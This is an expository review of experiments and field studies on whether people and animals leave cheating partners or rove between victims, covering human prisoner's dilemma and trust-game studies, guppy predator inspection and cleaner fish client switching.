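Cooperators almost never left each other, as Quit-for-Tat predicts, but about half of the students whose partners had cheated them were willing to play again. Cheats tried to leave their victims as often as the victims tried to leave them. This is the strongest evidence of anything like roving in these experiments, but a student who stayed out found no new victim, since all six possible partners were already in play. Cheats could also have been avoiding the retaliation they expected.

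### Does the option to leave raise cooperation?

Boone and Macy (1999), in *Unlocking the doors of the prisoner's dilemma*, set out two opposite predictions about how the option to leave affects cooperation. It makes players less dependent on each other, which weakens their reason to cooperate with their present partner. It also lets them be selective and stay with partners they like, which should strengthen cooperation. Their participants played a card game called "Trump", structured as a prisoner's dilemma.

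In the first experiment, the option to leave lowered dependence and raised selectivity. Dependence and selectivity each increased cooperation, but among different players. Because the option lowered one and raised the other, the effects cancelled out and the overall rate of cooperation did not change. In the second experiment, the option raised selectivity without lowering dependence, and cooperation rose, but only among participants who played defensively. Graser and colleagues describe the same two effects of being able to leave as escape for the victim and escape for the cheat.

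Hauk and Nagel found that the answer depends on what one counts. They compared three versions of their game:

| Version | Cooperated | Defected | Did not play | Cooperation in the games played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must play | 36% | 64% | – | 36% |
| A pair plays if either partner wants to | 38% | 26% | 36% | 58% |
| A pair plays only if both want to | 25% | 20% | 54% | 51% |

In both versions that let players choose whether to play, they cooperated in a larger share of the games that took place than in the version without a choice. As a share of all decisions, cooperation was no higher when either partner could insist on playing, and lower when both had to agree. Cooperators whose partners refused to play had no chance to cooperate. There were only three sessions of each version, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The gap between 36% and 25% was not statistically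 significant.

Both versions clearly reduced defection, because players who would otherwise have defected stayed out. This benefits the players if staying out is better than mutual defection.

Hauk also changed the payoff for mutual defection in an earlier set of sessions, from which two of the three versions above come. *Multiple prisoner's dilemma games with(out) an outside option* (Hauk 1999) reports that cooperation was much lower when mutual defection earned 1 point instead of losing 1, even though players could stay out for 0. Hauk's explanation is that people dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, so they will risk cooperating to escape a certain small loss but will settle for a certain small gain. Leaving also becomes a poor threat when mutual defection earns a point, because a player who leaves gives up that point.

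### Networks that players can rewire

In the next group of experiments, each player has many partners but makes one choice that applies to all of them. Leaving matters more here because a player who defects to punish one cheat also hurts every cooperative partner, while breaking a link affects only the cheat.

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) used this design in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*. The Harvard Gazette (2011) reports that nearly 800 volunteers took part, in groups of 20 to 30. According to *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, which reuses the data, a cooperator paid 50 points for each neighbour and each neighbour received 100. After every round there was an 80% chance of another.

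Cooperation stayed high only when players could change their links often. It declined when they could rarely change them, when the network was fixed, and when the computer reshuffled the network every round. Players tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, so defectors had fewer partners. Rand and colleagues take this as support for evolutionary models in which cooperation depends on how fast links change.

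Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, disputed that links have to change quickly. They pointed out that in the earlier experiment the computer picked the pairs whose links could change, and players could not refuse a new link. In their own experiment, groups of 24 people chose whom to drop and whom to approach, and only new links needed both players' consent. Everyone could see every other player's choices from the last five rounds.

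Each game had 12 rounds. Cooperation declined steadily when the network was fixed. When players could change links every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% until shortly before the end, then collapsed. One change of partner every three rounds was enough for a significant effect, and more frequent changes added progressively less. Wang and colleagues found no sign of a minimum rate below which changing partners failed to help.

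These players hardly ever left partners for defecting, the way Quit-for-Tat does. Only 10% of the changes they made ended a partnership, and cooperators accepted about 40% of the proposals they received from defectors. Cooperators ended up together mainly because they approached each other and because defectors approached other defectors more than twice as often as they approached cooperators. A Rover would have approached cooperators more often than defectors, but in this experiment everyone could see a Rover's record.

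The payoffs made dropping a defector unattractive. Mutual cooperation earned each player 4 points, and a cooperator lost only 1 point to a defector, so a player who could make one change gained more by adding a cooperator than by dropping a defector. But in some games almost everybody was linked to everybody else by round 4, so there were no links left to add, and dropping a defector no longer meant giving up the chance to add a cooperator. Mutual defection still earned 1 point, while having no link earned 0. Cooperators who met a few defectors in later rounds kept the links and began to defect themselves, which led others to do the same.

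Wang and colleagues then changed two payoffs so that a cooperator lost 5 points to a defector and two defectors lost 1 point each. The share of deletions rose to 22%. In seven of the nine games where players could change partners, cooperation was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. Theory based on self-interest alone did not predict this, since being cheated had also become worse. People followed a rule closer to Quit-for-Tat when having a defecting partner was worse than having none, and cooperation lasted longer.

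Wang's players could both choose partners and see partners' records, so either might have produced the cooperation. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018), in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, separated the two in an experiment with 2,675 participants, varying whether players could change links and how much they knew about one another's reputations. Reputation affected whom people chose as partners, but the level of cooperation depended only on whether links could change. When links were fixed, people cooperated more in networks whose members shared many neighbours, but shared neighbours made no difference when links could change. That agrees with Scholz and Ahn's view that players who choose their partners do not need a dense network to cooperate. In some realistic conditions, fixed networks reached the same level of cooperation as changing ones.

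Moving away from a bad neighbour is less effective than dropping one. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) had people play a prisoner's dilemma while moving around a partly empty grid. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as the players on their edges stopped tolerating defectors. Players moving on a grid cannot choose which individual partners to keep or leave, as players in a network can.

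### Leaving or punishing

People can respond to a defection by leaving, but they can also pay to punish the partner and then continue with them. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates* (Arai, Tooby and Cosmides, 2022) compared these two responses in 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan.

The researchers used a trust game in which one player has 100 points and sends some of them to a partner. The points triple on the way, and the partner decides how many to give back. The first player can then spend 10 points to take 30 from the partner, or spend more to take more. Each participant played both roles, one after the other. The researchers told half of the participants that they could switch partners afterwards, and the other half that they could not.

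About 38% of those who had the choice wanted to switch partners. Here too, people preferred to leave partners who had cheated them. The odds of wanting to switch were 4.5 times as high when the partner had returned 20% of the tripled points as when the partner had returned half.

Punishment also drove partners away. Among participants who had kept more than half of the points, 54% of those who lost points as punishment wanted to leave, compared with 31% of those who were not punished. The effect was strongest among participants who had returned 40%, which left the two players with nearly equal totals: 73% wanted to leave if punished and 33% if not. Participants who had returned less than their partner had sent were not significantly more likely to leave after a punishment.

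The study found no sign of roving. How much participants returned was unrelated to whether they wanted to switch partners. Those who kept more than half without being punished wanted to leave 31% of the time, while those who gave back half or more wanted to leave 34% of the time. If many participants had been Rovers, the first group would have wanted to leave much more often than the second.

The more people had paid to punish a partner, the more likely they were to want a new one, so they were not punishing to improve a partnership they meant to keep. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates* reports that people whose partner had punished them in the first round sent fewer points in the second, and more of them punished in turn. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, however, found that people who had punished a defector were far more likely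 to cooperate with that partner later than people who had not. They were as likely to do so as with a partner who had cooperated from the start. People may therefore punish to bargain with a partner in some settings and to retaliate before leaving in others.

Arai and colleagues also found that, in both countries, participants who thought the people around them in everyday life could easily find new friends and associates returned more points and punished less. Telling participants that they could switch partners in the game had no effect on how much they punished. All the partners were computer programs, the points were not worth real money, and the study ended before anybody met a new partner, so it measured what people wanted to do and not what they gained by leaving.

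People may also punish and leave for different reasons. In *To Punish or to Leave*, Martin and Cushman (2015) had one player divide money by a partly random method, so a player who meant to be fair could produce an unfair result, and one who meant to be unfair could produce a fair result. The other player could then either punish or reward, or change partners. They concluded that the two responses come from distinct mental processes. How people punish a mistake is therefore a poor guide to whether they would end a partnership over one.

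### What short games can show about evolution

In the evolutionary models, strategies that earn little disappear, but people who earn little in these experiments keep playing. So the experiments cannot test whether a mix of Quit-for-Tat players and Rovers would settle at a stable balance, or whether a rare Rover would spread. They can test whether people leave defectors, whether cooperators end up together and who earns more over 20 periods.

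People learn during an experiment, which partly substitutes for selection. In Hauk and Nagel's sessions where everyone had to play, the rate of cooperation rose from 28% in the first five series of games to 43% in the last five. When either partner could insist on playing, it rose from 32% to 45%. When both had to agree, it hardly changed. Students also learned to stop cooperating earlier in each series, whose end they knew in advance. Behaviour was still changing when the sessions finished, so it is unclear where it would have settled.

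Another serious difference from the models is that players in some experiments know which round is last. Cooperation collapsed in the final rounds of the games run by Scholz and Ahn and by Wang and colleagues. Rand and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by ending partnerships or games at random.

Most of the experiments also make roving difficult, because they use small groups whose members can recognise one another. Zhang and colleagues matched people anonymously, so their experiment is the fairest test of roving here, and most of the cheats in it stayed with their victims.

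Few people follow a fixed strategy. Hauk found that most students treated partners with identical histories differently, cooperating with some and defecting on others in the same period, and they kept doing so as they gained experience. When everyone had to play, only 19% of first-period decisions came from students who cooperated with all six partners, and 38% came from students who defected on all six. A model could represent the other students as choosing at random with set probabilities, but most of the models of leaving discussed so far do not.

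Participants also come to experiments with habits that suit their everyday lives. Scholz and Ahn suppose that students who played like Quit-for-Tat had learned to do so elsewhere, and Arai and colleagues' results on punishment also suggest that participants bring habits from outside. An experiment can record such habits without showing how people acquired them.

Outside the laboratory, Smith et al. (2018), in *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change*, followed a population of hunter-gatherers who often moved between camps. Cooperators still lived with other cooperators, as the theory requires. But the best predictor of how much a person cooperated was how much their current campmates did, which suggests that people adjusted to the camp they were in. The researchers conclude that their findings do not fit models in which some people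 are always cooperative and others always selfish, including models based on partner choice.

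## Do animals leave cheats or rove between victims?

Fish provide the clearest animal evidence on both strategies. Guppies and parrotfish move away from partners that have cheated them, and one kind of cleaner fish cheats more when it ranges more widely. But nobody appears to have shown that any animal behaves fully like a Rover.

An animal plays Quit-for-Tat only if it detects what its partner has just done, leaves because of it, and does better by leaving. Evidence of roving must show that cheats change partners more often than cooperators do, and that cheats benefit from doing so.

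### Guppies that move on

Guppies and sticklebacks sometimes leave their shoal to inspect a predator at close range. Inspectors are more likely to die, but the whole shoal benefits from what they learn, and each inspector's risk is lower if two approach together. Biologists usually count approaching as cooperation and hanging back as defection.

In *Tit for Tat*, Milinski, Külling and Kettler (1990) let sticklebacks watch another stickleback through a one-way mirror. The test fish moved closer to a trout when the other fish swam up to the trout than when the other fish appeared to go only half as close. Sticklebacks therefore respond to what a companion does, as both Tit-for-Tat and Quit-for-Tat require. The experiment did not test whether they would change companions.

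Alfieri and Dugatkin (1991), in *Guppies and the TIT FOR TAT strategy*, found that guppies could remember for at least four hours which of two fish had cooperated more during an inspection, and later chose to be near that fish. But since each guppy knew both fish, it may have been seeking out the cooperator or avoiding the defector.

Darden, James and colleagues, in *Trinidadian guppies use a social heuristic that can support cooperation among non-kin*, tested leaving on its own, with 136 female guppies. Each guppy swam in a lane with a predatory fish at one end and a shoal of four unfamiliar guppies in a transparent compartment at the other. In some lanes, a mirror made it seem that a companion was swimming with the guppy towards the predator. In the others, the guppy approached alone while the shoal stayed behind. The researchers had fed each shoal one of two diets, which gave it a distinctive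 smell.

Each guppy then spent ten minutes between two new shoals, one with the smell it had just met and one with an unfamiliar smell. Guppies that had approached the predator alone preferred the shoal with the unfamiliar smell. Guppies that had seen a companion beside them had no clear preference, and neither did guppies whose lane had led to an empty predator enclosure.

The lone guppies might simply have been avoiding a smell they associated with danger. To check this, Darden and colleagues put the food smells in the water without any shoal or mirror. After facing the predator, these guppies spent 45% of their shoaling time with the fish that had the new smell, not significantly different from half. The guppies in the main experiment were therefore reacting to companions that had not joined them.

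This is the best evidence that any animal follows Quit-for-Tat's rule for leaving defectors. The evidence that guppies stay with cooperators is weaker, and sorting depends on both behaviours. Darden and colleagues suggest that guppies may remember bad companions better than good ones. They did not measure whether guppies that moved on were safer in their next shoal, so the experiment does not show that leaving benefits them.

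Wild guppies constantly leave shoals and join others. Darden and colleagues' computer simulation showed that walking away from defectors could bring cooperators together even with this mixing. In *Evolution of non-kin cooperation*, Brask, Croft and colleagues (2019) sampled eight populations in four rivers in Trinidad and found that cooperative guppies do seem to associate with one another in the wild. Guppies recognise individuals, so friendships could also produce this pattern. *Fear of predation drives stable and differentiated social relationships in guppies* notes that fish with closer social ties cooperate more during inspections.

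Researchers disagree about whether inspecting a predator is a prisoner's dilemma. Dugatkin and Alfieri (1991), in *Tit-For-Tat in guppies*, treated it as one. *On the spurious occurrence of Tit-for-Tat in pairs of predator-approaching fish* (1997) offers a simpler explanation, that each fish watches the predator while trying to stay close to the other fish. Its experiments with mosquitofish reproduced the earlier finding that a fish goes closer to a predator when it is beside a mirror. A fish that turns back when its companion does may therefore be trying to stay close rather than retaliating. This objection is weaker against Darden and colleagues, whose guppies chose between shoals afterwards, in a different tank with no predator.

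One inspector may also be enough to inform everyone. *Guppies in large groups cooperate more frequently* therefore treats inspection as a volunteer's dilemma, in which each fish would prefer another to take the risk but does better by inspecting if nobody else will. In a prisoner's dilemma, a fish always does better by defecting. The model predicts that fish inspect less often in larger groups, but the guppies inspected more often.

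### Reef fish that change cleaners

The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* eats parasites off other reef fish, called its clients. Each cleaner stays in a small territory, its cleaning station, and may have more than 2,000 interactions a day. It also likes to eat the mucus that protects a client's skin, which counts as cheating. Clients visibly jolt when a cleaner bites them, so divers can count the bites.

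Some clients can reach only one cleaning station while others range over several, so the same reef has both forced and selective play. *Biological Markets* (Bshary and Noë, 2003) reports that long-nosed parrotfish, which can choose, returned to the same station for their next cleaning 65% of the time if their last visit had ended without a conflict over cheating. If the cleaner had bitten them, they went to a different station about 90% of the time. By comparison, cooperators in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with Beijing students left defectors only a third of the time.

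Parrotfish left cleaners that ignored them as well as cleaners that cheated them, so they seem to leave after bad service of any kind. When a cleaner ignored a parrotfish to serve another client, the typical parrotfish did not return to that station for its next cleaning.

Clients with only one station instead chase the cleaner after more than 60% of bites. In its next interaction with the same client, the cleaner typically causes no jolts, compared with an average of about five per 100 seconds. Clients that cannot leave therefore improve the cleaner's behaviour by punishing the cleaner.

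Leaving can also improve a partner's behaviour. In *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter (2005) trained 24 cleaners to eat from plastic plates that carried fish flakes and prawn, which they preferred. When cleaners in the fleeing group ate prawn, the experimenter pulled the plate away, and the first time in each session brought it back after a minute. When cleaners in the chasing group ate prawn, the experimenter chased them with the plate. The plate did not react to the control group. Each group had eight cleaners. At first, 91% of the items that the cleaners ate were prawn. After six training sessions, the fleeing and chasing groups ate significantly less prawn than before, even from a plate that no longer reacted, while the control group ate only prawn until it ran out.

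In the Quit-for-Tat models, leaving sorts players but never makes a defector cooperate. A cleaner that loses its meal, however, learns to cheat less, so a client may do well to return to it later. In the field, clients that could switch stations were bitten about as often as similar-sized clients that could only punish cleaners by chasing them, so switching seems to control cheating about as well as punishment does.

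Soares, Côté and colleagues (2008) found in *The cleaning goby mutualism* that clients of Caribbean cleaning gobies neither switch cleaners nor chase them. These gobies prefer parasites to mucus, so their clients have little cheating to control. This supports the view that parrotfish switch cleaners in response to cheating.

### Competing to be chosen

A client can choose a better cleaner without first being bitten. Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein developed this idea in 1994 as the theory of biological markets. In the theory, two classes of animals each control something the other wants, such as food or cleaning. Members of each class prefer partners that offer the best exchange, so members of the other class compete by offering more. If one class becomes scarce, its members should get more in return. Female baboons, for example, groom a mother before she lets them handle her infant, and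 they groom for longer when the group has fewer infants.

A Quit-for-Tat player stays with any partner that cooperates, however little that partner gives, and leaves one that cheats without knowing whether anyone better is available. A trader in a biological market compares offers and may leave a cooperator for a more generous one. Biological market theory applies even where cheating is impossible. Older male lazuli buntings, a North American songbird, let dull-coloured yearling males settle next to them. The yearlings cannot cheat by growing bright feathers mid-season to compete for females, so the older males have nothing to punish, but they still choose their neighbours.

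Cleaner fish choose between clients as market theory predicts. When a client that could visit other cleaning stations arrived at the same time as one that could not, cleaners served the one with a choice first in 65 of 66 cases. Bshary and Grutter reproduced this with two plates that carried equal amounts of food. The experimenter took one plate away if the cleaner did not feed from it first, and left the other until the cleaner came to it. Most cleaners learned to go first to the plate that would be removed, choosing it about 80% of the time by the end of training.

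Clients also use information that Quit-for-Tat does not. Clients that had apparently seen a cleaner treat another fish well almost always invited it to clean them, while those that had seen a conflict did so only about 15% of the time. Cleaners cheated less when clients that could go elsewhere were watching.

The prediction about scarcity has held up less well. According to Bshary and Noë's later review, *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics*, Triki and colleagues removed almost half the cleaners from a reef. The remaining cleaners should then have been able to bite more often. They served more of the clients that had a choice of stations, but did not bite more. One explanation is that well-fed cleaners have less reason to risk losing a client over a mouthful of mucus. Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between satiation and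 temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging*, likewise attribute the quality of service to both how full a cleaner is and how tempting the client's mucus is.

### A cleaner that roves

Most cheating cleaners stay put while their victims swim away, whereas in Dugatkin and Wilson's patch model the cheats travel. The closely related cleaner *Labroides bicolor* does travel. Oates, Manica and Bshary (2010), in *Roving and Service Quality in the Cleaner Wrasse Labroides bicolor*, used it to test the idea that mobile cheats escape control. They followed seven *L. bicolor* and ten *L. dimidiatus* for four hours each on reefs off Moorea, in French Polynesia.

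*L. bicolor* had much larger home ranges and cleaned clients throughout them. Clients jolted more often when their cleaner had a larger range, and after the researchers controlled for range size, the cleaner's species had no effect on jolt rate. This is the clearest evidence in any animal that cheating and mobility are correlated.

The reason is less clear. A cleaner that ranges widely meets each client less often, so a client's punishment or departure affects it less. But *L. bicolor* with larger ranges also started more of their interactions, and cleaners that control when an interaction happens can exploit their clients more. A comparison of 17 fish cannot separate the two effects.

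In *The shadow of the future* (2010), the same three researchers compared the behaviour of ten *L. bicolor* across different parts of their ranges. The fish spent most of their time in small central areas, and half of a fish's interactions typically took place in about 11% of its range. Clients jolted less in areas where they were likely to meet the same cleaner again soon, even after controlling for client size and species. Clients in rarely visited areas were just as likely to chase the cleaner or swim off, so weaker resistance there does not explain the extra cheating.

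These fish therefore cheat more where they are less likely to meet a client again. Unlike a Rover, *L. bicolor* returns to old clients and treats many of them fairly well. The two studies relate cheating to range size and location, so they do not show whether a cleaner moves on because it has just cheated.

Some evidence suggests that the cheats gain. *L. bicolor* have more scales in their stomachs than *L. dimidiatus*, according to Bshary and Noë's review, so they get more of the food that clients try to protect. But nobody has shown that wide-ranging cleaners survive longer or leave more offspring than those that stay put.

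Clients can also reduce the benefit of roving. Bshary moved *L. dimidiatus* cleaners 200 to 400 metres along the coast to stations where the local clients did not know them. Clients with access to only one station were wary of the newcomers, fleeing in about 16% of interactions and chasing them without apparent reason in about 26%. At first the newcomers did not cheat these clients. In about 80% of encounters they spent the whole time stroking the client with their fins, which calms the client but keeps the cleaner from eating. After a day, the clients still fled and chased more than usual.

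Bshary and Noë note that this reception reduces what a roving cleaner could gain. In theory, roving is unprofitable when each new partnership starts with a loss. Here the victims impose that loss by chasing the newcomer, which gives up meals. Clients that could visit other stations treated newcomers normally from the start. Models of trust-building assume that partners need an initial loss because either can leave, but on the reef only the clients that could not leave imposed one. Mills and Côté, in *Crime and punishment in a roaming cleanerfish*, similarly suggest that punishing *L. dimidiatus* may work largely because it stays in one place.

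### Unequal partners

Cleaning is not a prisoner's dilemma for most clients. About 85% of client species do not hunt fish of a cleaner's size, so they cannot exploit a cleaner or play Tit-for-Tat, which requires defecting in return. Leaving a cheat still makes sense for them, but the thresholds for Quit-for-Tat do not apply, because they were calculated for games in which either player could gain by cheating.

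Bshary and the theorist Rufus Johnstone modelled this unequal case. In their model, cooperation can last even if only one partner can cheat and the two meet only once, provided the victim can end the encounter when it wants to. The less control the victim has, the more the relationship turns into parasitism. The model fits observations of one slow-swimming pufferfish, which jolts in every interaction with adult cleaners and tries to avoid them.

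*Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* applies this reasoning to each bite within an encounter. As a cleaner removes parasites, fewer remain to eat and mucus becomes more tempting. But the client has less to gain by staying, so it may leave sooner. On balance, cleaners cooperate more as an encounter goes on.

Even Bshary and Noë disagree about whether a cleaner fish defects when it bites off some of a client's mucus. For Noë, a cleaner that will serve a client only if it can also take some mucus is demanding more for its service, and biting and chasing are ways of bargaining. Bshary calls the bite cheating because it benefits the cleaner at the client's expense, and he thinks cleaners would become parasites if clients did not control them. He also doubts that a client that swims off is bargaining. He thinks a bad experience makes it less inclined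 to return, so it behaves much as a Quit-for-Tat player does.

Parrotfish might also switch stations for reasons unrelated to the cleaner's conduct. They range over several stations, and even after a visit without conflict they went elsewhere for their next cleaning about a third of the time. Cleaners bite clients more when the clients carry few parasites, and such clients also have less need of another cleaning soon. By the time they want one, they may have swum to another part of the reef. It is harder to explain in this way why clients avoided a cleaner after watching it mistreat another fish, since the other fish's treatment should not affect their own need for cleaning. An experiment that gave clients good or bad service at random, whatever their parasite load, would test whether bad service itself makes them switch.
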